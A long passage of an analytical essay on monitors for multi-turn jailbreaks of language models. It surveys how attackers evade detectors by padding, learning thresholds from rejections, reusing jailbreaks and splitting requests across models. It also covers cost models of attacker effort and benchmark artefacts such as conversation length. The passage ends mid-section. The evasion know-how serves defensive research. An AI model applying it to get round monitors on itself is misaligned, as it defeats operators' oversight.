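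Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, showed that an intruder could do the same damage with a sequence of system calls that the detector accepted as normal. They called this a mimicry attack. One technique is to pad the attack with extra calls. An attacker can make nearly every system call in a way that has no effect on the attack, and so can choose whichever extra calls make the whole sequence look familiar. Wagner and Soto modified an existing attack until it worked without alerting the intrusion detector pH.

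They assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works, since a widely used program is hard to keep secret. They also criticised testing detectors on currently popular attacks. If a detector becomes common, attackers have a reason to change their methods, which can make it less effective.

Defenders responded by recording more about each system call, such as the program's position in its code. Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues then developed an automated way to evade these detectors in *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis*. According to *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (2018), researchers have responded to new system-call detectors with padded attacks and attacks too small to detect.

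But padding has not always worked well. *Unsupervised Anomaly-based Malware Detection using Hardware Features* (2014) reports that padding made malicious code look more normal up to a point, but that further padding made it stand out again. Detection performance fell by at most 6.5%. *Mimicry Resilient Program Behavior Modeling with LSTM based Branch Models* (2018) concedes that an attacker could in theory imitate what any behaviour model accepts, but argues that a more detailed model leaves less room to do so.

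Interleaving harmless turns in a conversation is similar to this padding, except that the harmless turns can disrupt the attack. They stay in the conversation and can change how the model answers later messages, whereas a system call with no effect leaves the rest of the attack unchanged. An attacker who pads a conversation may therefore have to repair the attack as well as disguise it.

### What a rejection gives away

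Some defences for image classifiers store earlier queries, which makes them more like a trajectory monitor. An attacker who can't see inside a classifier usually sends it hundreds or thousands of nearly identical images and watches how the answers change. The defence compares each new image with the stored ones and rejects the query or bans the account if two are too similar. The reasoning resembles Kulkarni's: the attack depends on similar queries, so an attacker who avoids them should have to give up the attack.

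Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, tested this reasoning on four such defences. One of them, Blacklight, stopped all six standard attacks every time. Disguising the queries with random changes, such as small rotations and shifts, raised the attack success rate to 35% at most and usually left it at or near zero, because changes large enough to hide the similarity also spoiled the information the attack needed.

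The attacks did far better when they used the defence's own responses. The attacker can learn from which queries are rejected and which are accepted how similar a query can be to earlier ones, and then keep queries just outside that limit. Against each of the three defences that reject queries, the best attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on every dataset. It still needed similar queries, but not as similar as the defences' designers had assumed.

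The change from near 0% to near 100% describes Blacklight best. One standard attack already beat another defence, which classifies malware, 91% of the time. The fourth defence bans accounts, and the standard attacks beat it just by using 2 to 21 accounts.

Feng and colleagues also tried to repair Blacklight. A stricter limit raised its false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, but each of the six attacks succeeded more than 63% of the time. Adding a second defence didn't help much either, since one attack succeeded 95% of the time against the pair.

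A conversation monitor that visibly blocks a reply gives the attacker the same kind of information, and silent flagging avoids this only by letting the reply through. Feng and colleagues considered a defence that returns random answers instead of rejections, but they argue that an attacker could still recognise such answers by studying their pattern. Random answers could even help the attacker, because sending the same unaltered image twice might produce a wrong label.

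### How defenders and attackers responded

The most encouraging response for trajectory monitors is a defence that looks at the whole sequence of queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the most similar earlier ones and examines the shape of the resulting network. A typical attack tries many variations around one image and then moves on to another, which produces a tree. Feng's method can make individual queries less similar, but the tree remains. The method's success rate was 4.08% against this defence, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA, another of the defences that Feng and colleagues had broken. The new defence had a false positive rate of 0.04%.

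*AdvQDet* (2024) reports an even better result, with no successful attacks and detection within about three queries on average. Feng's method adapts to any defence that rejects queries, so these tests were harder than a fixed list of attacks. But the method predates both defences and was not designed to hide the shape of a whole sequence of queries.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports a more recent test that interleaved attack queries, in their original order, with thousands of harmless ones. The defence first groups similar queries, which removes most of the harmless ones. It then checks whether the classifier's answers within a group depend on one another over time, as they tend to when an attacker uses each answer to choose the next query. The defence found 98 to 100% of the attack queries, with false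 positive rates of up to 9%. However, the harmless queries were selected at random rather than chosen to mislead the defence.

Lee and colleagues also ran Feng's method against the grouping stage alone, and it never succeeded within 50,000 queries. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because on one of the two image collections the method also failed every time against Blacklight. Feng and colleagues had beaten Blacklight on that collection 82% and 98% of the time with the same two types of attack, so the newer test evidently used a less effective version of the method or harder conditions. The test also used only 20 images from each collection.

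Attackers have also continued to improve. Lee and colleagues themselves found a way past Blacklight that needs far less probing than Feng's. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes an attack whose queries vary so much that Blacklight never detected it, although Blacklight detected competing attacks 95 to 100% of the time. It is unclear how these newer attacks, which beat an old defence, would do against one that examines the whole sequence.

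### Padding and delay against a classifier that retrains

None of these experiments let both sides keep adapting. *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) did, using classifiers that identify encrypted internet traffic. The classifier can't read the contents, so it judges a connection by the sizes, directions and timing of its first 30 packets, the small units in which data travels. The defender is a censor, and the evader tries to make blocked traffic look like traffic from a particular permitted application. The evader can enlarge or delay packets, but can't shrink, reorder, add or remove them.

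The evader never queried the censor's classifier. It trained on substitute classifiers, using separate data, and relied on the real one making similar mistakes. At first, 82.4% of its disguised connections passed as the application it was imitating. Then, in each of four rounds, the censor retrained on examples of disguised traffic and the evader retrained in response. The evader's success rate fell to 62.8%, then to about 52%, 47% and finally 43.5%, so each round helped the censor less than the one before. The success rate of the best competing evasion method fell to 17.8%, so the outcome also depended heavily on the evader's skill.

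Wu and colleagues also varied what the classifier could observe. The accuracy score in the table is macro F1, which reflects both missed and mistaken identifications and weights every type of traffic equally.

| What the classifier observes | Successful evasion | Accuracy score on undisguised traffic |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 packets | 82.4% | 97.2% |
| First 50 packets | 43.6% | 98.8% |
| First 100 packets | 26.1% | 97.7% |
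| Direction and timing only | 42.3% | 62.1% |
| Direction only | 2.7% | 41.5% |

Extending the window to 50 packets reduced evasion about as much as four rounds of retraining had, and extending it to 100 reduced it much further. Neither change reduced accuracy, though the censor had to wait longer to decide. But the evader altered only the first 30 packets in every case. An evader who knew about the longer window would presumably keep going, so we can learn little from these results about padding that lasts for a whole conversation. Direction, shown in the last row, was almost impossible to disguise because the evader couldn't change it, but on its own it was a poor guide to what the traffic was.

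All these figures assume that the evader sees the whole 30-packet window before altering any of it. Wu and colleagues call this an upper bound, not a realistic attack. When the evader had to commit to each packet before seeing the next, average success was 33.2% on one set of traffic and 5.6% on another, compared with 82.0% and 81.8% with the full view. An attacker in a conversation is between these two situations. They can plan their own messages in advance, but they can't know how the model will reply and can't revise a turn after sending it.

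### How much carries over to conversations

The detectors that Nasr and colleagues broke looked for hostile instructions in text, and the defences with memory looked for similar images. None of these systems tracked the trajectory of a conversation. An image attacker can also make tiny numerical changes, while someone writing to a chatbot has to choose words that make sense. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that automated attacks on language models are less reliable than those on image classifiers. The comparison is a reason to distrust claims made without adaptive tests, but it can't replace tests on trajectory monitors themselves.

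Defenders can also object that real attackers rarely see a detector's scores, but this weakens only the automated results against the four text detectors. The people in the competition learned only what the agent did and whether they had succeeded. Feng's attacks on the defences with memory relied on whether queries were accepted or rejected, and the evader in *NetGuise* got no feedback from the censor's classifier. An attacker with less feedback may need many more attempts, each of which takes effort and carries risk, but may still succeed.

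The word "any" goes further than the evidence. PIGuard stopped about half of the adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini, and the defences that examine whole sequences of queries have so far done well against the strongest attack on their predecessors. The general argument also doesn't prove that E ∩ P always contains something an attacker can find. A detector will make errors, but they may all be harmless conversations it flags or odd inputs that would never work as attacks. On the other side, Nasr and colleagues point out that an experiment that fails to break a defence doesn't prove it secure.

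They also call detectors "useful—but limited", because detectors are easy to install and can stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. A trajectory monitor may be poorly suited to stopping such attackers. Kulkarni's monitor missed many of the apparently opportunistic attempts by real users, all of which a simpler single-turn filter had already flagged.

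## The case that monitoring pays by raising the attacker's costs

Supporters of monitoring can accept most of the evidence that determined attackers get through and still argue that monitoring is useful, just as a museum lock is useful if picking it takes longer than thieves will spend to get what is behind it. They ask how much effort each successful attack takes and how many attackers would make that effort.

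Nasr and colleagues reject this standard, arguing that a defence does not provide real security if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. But many would-be attackers have no such cluster, and others would not rent one for a single answer.

### A simple cost model

Suppose that an attempt, meaning one attack conversation, succeeds with probability p if the monitor does not stop it, and that the monitor stops it in time with probability d. The attempt then succeeds with probability p(1 − d). If all attempts are alike and independent, the expected number needed for one success is

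N = 1 ÷ (p(1 − d))

The reasoning is the same as for a die, which shows a six once in six throws and so takes six throws on average to produce one. If the operator bans an account after every stopped attempt, the attacker loses an average of dN accounts. With a cost of a for each attempt and b for each replacement account, the expected cost of a success is

C = (a + db) ÷ (p(1 − d))

The numbers in the table are invented, based on p = 0.3, ten turns per attempt, $2 of effort per attempt and $10 per account. The turn counts are upper limits because a stopped conversation ends early.

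| Share of attempts stopped (d) | Attempts | Turns, at most | Accounts lost | Cost of one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 33 | 0 | $7 |
| 0.8 | 16.7 | 167 | 13 | $167 |
| 0.98 | 167 | 1,667 | 163 | $1,967 |

The number of attempts an attacker needs depends on the share of attacks the monitor misses. Raising recall from 80% to 98% cuts that share from 20% to 2%, which multiplies the expected number of attempts by ten. If an adaptive attacker can lower recall from 98% to 90%, the expected number falls from 167 to 33.

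Disguise has a drawback for the attacker in this model too. Suppose that padding lowers d from 0.8 to 0.5 but also disrupts the attack, lowering p from 0.3 to 0.1. The attacker then needs 20 attempts instead of 16.7. Against the monitor that stops 98%, the same padding would reduce the number of attempts from 167 to 20 if it also lowered d to 0.5. Disguise is therefore most useful against the best monitors, although the result depends on how much harmless conversation the attacker needs as cover.

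A disguise can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* for two attacks that split up the request and obscured the reply. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but this fell to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the gap between the two attacks because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

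### From cost to deterrence

Making an attack harder prevents it only if the attacker gives up. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could estimate how often attackers give up, measuring difficulty in time rather than attempts. A red team, which attacks a system on the developer's behalf to find its weaknesses, tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests while the developer records how long each member spends evading the safeguards. Instead of banning accounts during the test, the developer tells members when it would have banned them and adds time to their totals. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

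The developer then adjusts an estimate of how likely an attacker is to succeed after a given amount of work:

p_after(r/Q + E(r)) = p_before(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number an attacker would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the number of days spent evading the safeguards. For example, an attacker who needs 60 requests and makes three a day would take 20 days on an unprotected model. If evasion takes another 40 days, the attacker needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success. The last step is to estimate how long attackers are willing to keep going. In this example, the safeguards would prevent someone who quits after a month from making all 60 requests, but would only delay someone willing to spend a year.

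Clymer and colleagues apply the method to novices with less than $30,000 and describe it as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The method is less reassuring about attackers who expect to profit. When Anthropic announced its Fable 5 model, it wrote that it expected people who could make money from cyberattacks to be motivated to get past the safeguards.

### Attempts that are not alike

In the simple model, every attempt has the same independent chance of success, so even an attacker with a low chance per attempt is likely to succeed after enough attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per attempt, which produces about a 60% chance of at least one success in 90 attempts and 98% in 400.

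In practice, some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes this point about the models the institute's red team attacks. Because requests vary in this way, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats repeated attempts at one request separately from attempts at requests chosen at random.

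If half of all requests succeed 55% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, the average success rate is 30%. An attacker who picks a new request at random each time then needs an average of 3.3 attempts for a success. One who wants a particular answer needs 1.8 attempts if the request is easy and 20 if it is hard. With a monitor that stops 80% of attempts, those two figures rise to 9 and 100. An average success rate can therefore make a monitor look weaker than it is against hard requests and stronger than it is against easy ones.

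The monitor's misses may also be correlated. A monitor that stops 98% of attempts might miss any attack 2% of the time, or it might always stop 98% of attack methods and never stop the other 2%. In the second case, an attacker who tries one method after another finds a working one after about 50 attempts. At the invented prices above, the search costs about $590. Each success after that costs $7, the same as with no monitor.

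### A method that works again

An attacker who can reuse a method pays to find it only once. If finding the method costs F and each success with it costs c, then n successes cost an average of F/n + c each. In the example, 100 successes would cost about $13 each, compared with $1,967 if the monitor's misses were independent. The attacker can also share the method with people who didn't pay to find it.

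Anthropic includes this distinction in a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks used in cyberattacks. The scale has four components: how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others can obtain it. A method that works on a single vulnerability scores zero for breadth. Anthropic considers generalisable methods far more damaging, because an attacker can use them against many targets.

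How long a reusable method keeps working then matters as much as how hard it was to find. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that updates its safeguards every 24 hours using newly discovered jailbreaks. It also pays people to report jailbreaks, and buys them on the black market if the price falls to what a novice might pay. In one simulation with example figures, the estimated risk took three months to cross the developer's limit after a jailbreak that defeated all the safeguards became available to everyone. That left time for repairs because each attacker's project took weeks or months. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the approach would probably fail for harms that need only a few requests.

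### When software makes the attempts

If automation reduces the cost of an attempt from $2 to one cent, the 167 attempts needed against the strongest monitor cost $1.67, but the 163 lost accounts still cost about $1,630. A monitor that only blocks conversations therefore adds almost nothing to an automated attacker's costs. Nearly all the deterrence comes from the bans, and it disappears if new accounts are cheap or the attacker can continue somewhere else.

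Testers already automate such attempts. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a red team at the AI Security Institute that used an algorithm to send thousands of questions and prompts to a system that had refused a request, until it gave a detailed answer. The newspaper withheld the system's name. The number of messages alone is weak evidence of how much effort an attack takes someone with the right software, though no attacker would type that many by hand for one answer.

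### What counts as an attempt

The model also needs a unit. It counted a whole conversation as one attempt, but a conversation may contain several tries. Corll summarises a study by Yang and colleagues which found that multi-turn jailbreaks are roughly equivalent to repeating a single-turn attack. Success followed the curve

S(k) = A − Be^(−ck)

where k is the number of attempts and A, B and c are constants. Independent attempts are a special case. If each try succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, which is the same curve with A = B = 1 and c = −ln(1 − q). If A is below 1, success levels off, as it would if some requests never worked.

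Suppose a five-turn attack succeeds 30% of the time and consists of five independent tries. Each try then needs only a 6.9% chance of success, since 1 − 0.931⁵ is about 0.3. Comparing one such conversation with one single-turn attack would make the multi-turn method look more than four times as effective, but only because the attacker tried five times. A fair estimate of the attacker's effort should count messages or queries.

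A trajectory monitor can detect repetition within a conversation. Corll's scoring rule adds 0.7, enough on its own to block the conversation, when at least three consecutive pairs of user messages share most of their three-word sequences. But if the tries really are interchangeable, an attacker loses nothing by making each one in a new conversation, where there is no trajectory to track.

But the equivalence is only partial. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five automated multi-turn attacks under equal conditions. The table shows their success rates on GPT-5. In the first column, each attack ran as its designers intended, with up to 50 messages. In the second, each attack was limited to ten messages and no restarts. The third column uses the same limits but counts a success only if three automated judges all agree.

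| Attack | Up to 50 messages | Up to 10 messages | Up to 10 messages, all judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |

Three of the attacks succeeded much less often with the smaller budget, so they had relied a good deal on repeated searching, but Crescendo did no worse. In a separate test, repeated runs of Crescendo's single strategy eventually did about as well as runs that each used a different strategy, which fits the resampling account. But when Zhang and colleagues swapped parts between the attacks, the method of writing the messages made the most difference, so the quality of the attempts matters as well as their number.

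The last column shows a further problem with counting. Foot-In-The-Door falls from 65.4% to 7.6% when the judges must agree, so most of its apparent successes were doubtful. More attempts also give a judge more chances to err. According to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, if a judge has a false positive rate f, the chance of at least one false success in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − f)ᴷ. With a false positive rate of 1%, a judge would report at least one success in about 60% of cases after 90 attempts, even if every attempt had failed.

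*MultiBreak* (2026) offers evidence against the equivalence. It allowed one attempt per harmful goal and found that multi-turn conversations exposed more weaknesses than single prompts, because messages that were harmless alone became effective in sequence. But each multi-turn attempt had two to six turns, so the attacker still got several messages.

### Costs measured in hours

The most common measure of the effort an attack takes in practice is hours of red teaming. The UK government reports that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most requests in a subject, rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the difference at 40-fold for two models released six months apart, but only for certain kinds of request. Every system the institute tested remained vulnerable.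 In May 2026, The New York Times reported that the institute's red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

The most detailed figures are for Constitutional Classifiers, the monitors Anthropic uses to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of red teaming but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. This version checked the user's messages and the model's replies separately, and Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this by getting replies that looked harmless without the question.

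Their new system judges each part of a reply as the model writes it, in the context of the conversation so far. A simple classifier checks all traffic using the model's activations and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate language model. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block. Because it does not compute trajectory features, its results show the benefit of using conversational context but not of tracking the conversation's trajectory.

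In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions at least half as well as an unprotected model would. The refusal rates are for real traffic.

| System | Red-team queries | Serious weaknesses | Queries per weakness | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on messages and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 0.073% |
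| Whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 0.038% |
| Whole exchange, two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Reading the whole exchange roughly doubled the number of queries per weakness found, but took 50% more computing. The final system needed only 3.5% as much computing as the one with separate checks. But these rates come from very few weaknesses. If the final system were no better than the oldest one in the table, we would expect 198,000 queries to reveal 3.7 weaknesses, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the rewards for the two-stage test, so the rows are not perfectly comparable.

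The red team spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and the person who found its one serious weakness took 30. Both numbers measure effort, but someone deciding whether to start should consider the larger one, because most of the hours led nowhere. If the person who succeeds shares the method, others can use it without repeating the work. No tester found a method that answered all eight questions in that much detail. Nobody in the paid programme found such a method against the two-stage system either, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

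Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports newer figures for safeguards against cyberattacks. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on the model without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. Another company, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. An automated attacker from the company Gray Swan obtained useful information for 2 of 200 harmful or borderline questions. These results are encouraging, but 74 hours is far less than 1,736, and a failed search shows only that success probably takes more effort than the testers put in.

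Trajectory Labs got working attacks in four sessions by combining Fable 5.1 with a less capable model. The testers split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, and the weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results on their own. If so, the safeguards on Fable 5.1 add little to the effort those particular attacks require, because a monitor can't force an attacker to spend more effort than the next easiest route to the same result would take.

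## Whether monitors detect the attack or features of the test data

A monitor makes attacks harder only if it responds to something the attacker needs. Suppose the museum's staff test a monitor on attacks that all last ten turns and on ordinary visits that last about three. A program that only counted turns would score almost perfectly, but it would miss the visitor who learns the answer in three questions. Length in this test is an artefact, a difference between the two groups that comes from how the staff collected them. An attacker can change an artefact without weakening the attack, so the disguise takes almost no effort.

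### A near-perfect score from conversation length

Ozmen and Majumdar found an artefact of this kind in their own results. They measure performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a classifier scores a random member of the group it is looking for above a random member of the other group. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless conversations score 0.5 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in three of the four pairings of an attack with a harmless conversation, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

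They ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks against four models. One language model wrote the attacker's messages and another judged the replies. An attack ended when the judge marked it a success or after eight turns, and 69.6% succeeded. The classifiers then separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.991, using measures of the path's shape such as its total length, its directness and the timing of sudden changes.

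Nearly all of this came from the number of turns. Every failed attack lasted eight turns, because the attacker kept trying until the limit, while successful attacks took an average of 3.3. Removing the turn count from the data left the AUROC at 0.991, because total path length carries the same information. *PsychoPass* plots every message as a point, so an eight-turn conversation has 16 points joined by 15 steps, and a three-turn conversation has 6 points joined by 5. Unless the steps differ greatly in size, the first path is about three times as long as the second, and a classifier can work out the turn count from the path length.

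Ozmen and Majumdar then kept only the attacks that had lasted at least six turns and cut each one to its first six. The AUROC fell to between 0.653 and 0.700, depending on the classifier and the type of embedding. To estimate how much of the original result was due to length, they converted each AUROC into a distance between the two groups:

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. An AUROC of 0.991 gives d = 3.35, and 0.700 gives d = 0.74. If length and shape contribute independently, their squared distances add, so shape accounts for 0.74² ÷ 3.35², or about 5%, and length for the other 95%. The split is approximate because the two AUROCs come from different sets of attacks.

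By the paper's counts, the six-turn set contains nearly all of the failures but only about 640 of roughly 5,240 successes (12%). These attacks succeeded slowly, so the result may not apply to the quick successes that made up most of the original data. An attack that succeeded on exactly the sixth turn also leaves the harmful reply in the data, which makes the attack easier to recognise.

The remaining signal could come from the identity of the model under attack. Attack success rates ranged from 48% to 81% across models. If each model was attacked equally often, a classifier given only the model's identity would reach an AUROC of about 0.66 on the full set. The six-turn set has a different mix of successes, so this figure doesn't carry over directly. But the features include the path of the model's replies, which might well reveal which model wrote them. Testing the classifier on each model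 separately would show whether it relies on this information.

### Early warning, but of what?

A monitor is more useful if it can flag an attack early, so Ozmen and Majumdar repeated the six-turn test with fewer and fewer turns. The table compares the AUROC of their simpler classifier with that of the safety filter Llama Guard 4.

| Turns available | Path features | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
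| 6 | 0.697 | 0.575 |
| 5 | 0.668 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.648 | 0.494 |
| 3 | 0.630 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.609 | 0.488 |

The path features have some predictive value after only two turns, when Llama Guard does no better than chance. But every conversation in this test lasted at least six turns, and that information would not be available to a live monitor at turn two. The average successful attack would have been over by turn four.

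More importantly, every conversation in the study is an attack, so the study cannot measure how often the classifiers would flag harmless conversations. The classifiers learned to predict which attacks would succeed, which also makes the comparison with Llama Guard unfair. If Llama Guard flags an attack that later fails, the test counts that as an error, even though an operator would want the alarm.

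The missing comparison matters because the same feature can mean opposite things in different datasets. A long path is a sign of failure in *PsychoPass*, so adding five harmless turns to a successful three-turn attack would make it look more like a failed one. The same five turns would make the conversation look more suspicious in Kulkarni's data, where long paths are a sign of an attack. Neither result shows what path length would indicate in ordinary traffic.

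### Attacks that move less than ordinary chats

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) found the same problem in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. Their simplest monitor combines how far the conversation has drifted from its opening, how much sensitive information it has accumulated, and whether the model is refusing less often. It reached an AUROC of 0.9999 on CoSafe, a public collection of conversations. But all 750 attacks had three user messages and all 1,050 non-attack conversations had one, so counting messages alone gave an AUROC of 1.0.

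Mishra and colleagues then compared the same attacks with 132 harmless conversations, also with three user messages, from ShareGPT, a collection of chats shared by ChatGPT users. The AUROC fell to 0.083, far worse than guessing. When an attack was paired with a harmless conversation, the harmless one had the higher score about 92% of the time. The drift signal responds to any change of subject, and people chatting with a model change the subject freely, whereas these attackers stayed close to theirs. An attacker would not need to disguise such a conversation from a monitor that looks for drift.

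### Where DeepContext's conversations came from

*PsychoPass* and the CoSafe test are unusually easy to check, because turn count separates the groups almost completely. In other studies, several smaller differences may combine. DeepContext, the detector with a memory that it updates at every turn, has an F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are attacks:

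F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

DeepContext had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.83, which means it caught about 174 of 210 attacks and flagged about 28 of 800 harmless conversations, a false positive rate of 3.5%. F1 also depends on how common attacks are in the test. If only one conversation in a thousand were an attack, about 2% of alarms would be real attacks at the same recall and false positive rate.

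Albrethsen and colleagues did not match the attacks and the harmless conversations by length. The attacks have a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations four, so flagging every conversation with seven or more turns would catch at least half of the attacks. The paper compares DeepContext with nine other detectors, but none of them simply counts turns.

They did not match subject or style either. The harmless conversations come from four collections, with 200 from each: general chat, instruction following, a helpful assistant, and function calling, in which a model operates other software. The attacks come from six collections of jailbreaks and red-team conversations, with 35 from each. No collection supplied both harmless conversations and attacks, so anything that identifies the collection also shows whether a conversation is an attack. DeepContext had also been trained on other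 conversations from at least three of these ten collections, which may have given it an advantage over its competitors.

There is some evidence that DeepContext does recognise harmful content. On JailbreakBench, a set of single prompts in which the harmless and harmful ones cover similar subjects, it caught every harmful prompt with a precision of 0.95. Because each test is a single prompt, neither the length of a conversation nor its trajectory can explain the result. The test supports DeepContext as a content filter but doesn't show how much its memory of earlier turns contributes.

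### A larger and more careful test

Hu and colleagues built a much better test set for their detector, with 5,856 jailbreaks and 8,182 harmless conversations. They removed test conversations that shared an opening or an ending with the training data, so the detector could not have succeeded by memorising those openings and endings. The detector reached an F1 of 0.94, with a recall of 92.1% and a false positive rate of 2.8%.

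They also tried to rule out conversation length as an explanation for the result. The test includes 278 harmless conversations that they generated to be long, and the real chats run to as many as 86 messages, while most of the attacks are no longer than about 30. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though they did not pair each attack with a harmless conversation of similar length.

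The subject of the conversations is a bigger concern. About 81% of the harmless conversations come from four collections of general chat that also supplied training data. Only 382, or 5%, come from the two groups that deal with sensitive subjects such as penetration testing, where a company hires people to attack its own systems. Another 1,056 are generated conversations that resemble attacks in other ways, for example by becoming steadily more complex. The detector's false positive rate amounts to about 230 false alarms. If they all fell among these 1,438 harder conversations, the rate there would be 16%, which would matter to an operator whose users discuss such subjects.

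Writing style may also differ between the attacks and the harmless conversations. Hu and colleagues' tables list about 55% of the attacks as generated for the project, compared with about 15% of the harmless conversations, so a detector that learned to recognise the generator's prose would score better on this data. A detector might also pick up the abrupt join in 729 attacks that consist of a harmless conversation with a hostile message inserted near the end. A real attacker could smooth over that join with a sentence or two.

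In one experiment, they replaced the part of the detector that relates messages to one another with a simple average, which is the same whatever order the messages come in. The AUROC fell only from 0.987 to 0.960, so most of the separation between the two groups doesn't depend on how the conversation develops. Recall fell more sharply, from 92.1% to 75.6%, and the false positive rate rose from 2.8% to 4.6%. The replaced part therefore adds something important, but the gain may not come from tracking the trajectory, because that part can also examine individual words, and averaging discards the number of messages as well as their order. Shuffling the messages and running the full detector again would test the effect of order more directly.

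### Controls that expose an artefact

The easiest control is to report how well the number of turns alone distinguishes attacks from harmless conversations. Ozmen and Majumdar also recommend giving results with and without equal lengths, since the gap indicates how much the results depend on length. Even with equal lengths, a monitor could detect differences in topic instead of the attack, so Yan and colleagues paired their attacks with harmless conversations on the same topics. Their monitor still reached an AUROC of 0.908 to 0.915, so it was not relying on topic alone.

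TurnGate's designers used one system to write both the attacks and the harmless conversations, which helps control for style. Mishra and colleagues likewise generated attacks and harmless "twins" from similar templates, with the same topics and eight user messages each. Their simple monitor had an AUROC of 0.598 on these, barely better than chance. GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose model that read the whole transcript, separated the attacks from their twins perfectly, so the text contained enough information to tell them apart.

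Even twins can contain artefacts. In one type of attack, the user gathers facts about a private person, while in the harmless twin the user asks about a historical figure such as Marie Curie. The software that counts names recognised famous names more often than the invented names of the private people. As a result, the simple monitor usually gave the harmless twin the higher score, and its AUROC for this type of attack was 0.159.

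Rewording the test data can show whether a detector depends on stock phrases. Mishra and colleagues also trained a small neural network on their three signals, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993 on the original twins. They then had a language model write eight paraphrases of every template. When they retrained and tested the network on these more varied conversations, its AUROC fell to 0.829. A version with extra training to ignore the type of attack scored 0.919 both times.

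In a harder test, Mishra and colleagues trained the network on two of their three types of attack and tested it on the third. It scored 1.000 on attacks that gradually wear down the model's refusals, 0.447 on attacks that split up a request, and 0.000 on attacks that gather personal facts. In the last case, the network gave every attack a lower score than every harmless conversation.

Researchers can also hold out an entire source of data from training, as in the tests that Kulkarni's monitor failed. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this for detectors of single malicious prompts, using 105,000 prompts from 18 collections. A classifier that read a model's activations had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same collections, and 0.912 when each collection in turn was left out of training. Another classifier identified which collection a prompt came from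 with 96.6% accuracy. Fomin tried several standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight in training, but none closed the gap. The problem may be worse for conversations, which contain more clues to their source than single prompts.

Finally, the harmless conversations should include real ones. Sheta and colleagues tested one detector on the same 537 attacks, all written by people, against two sets of harmless conversations. The first set was 183 generated chats on subjects such as cooking and travel, most of them two turns long. The second was 2,000 real conversations from the WildChat collection, chosen to match the attacks in length. The AUROC was 0.98 with the generated chats and 0.76 with the real ones. With an alarm threshold chosen on the generated chats, the detector flagged more than 90% of the real conversations, so an operator who had trusted the first test would have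 had to switch the monitor off.

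## How harmless turns change the score under different scoring rules

A monitor that scores each turn accurately still has to combine the scores into one verdict on the conversation. How much an attacker gains from padding or interleaving depends heavily on the scoring rule. Some rules lower the score with every harmless turn, while rules that leave the score unchanged tend to raise more false alarms in long, innocent conversations.

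### Eight rules and one conversation

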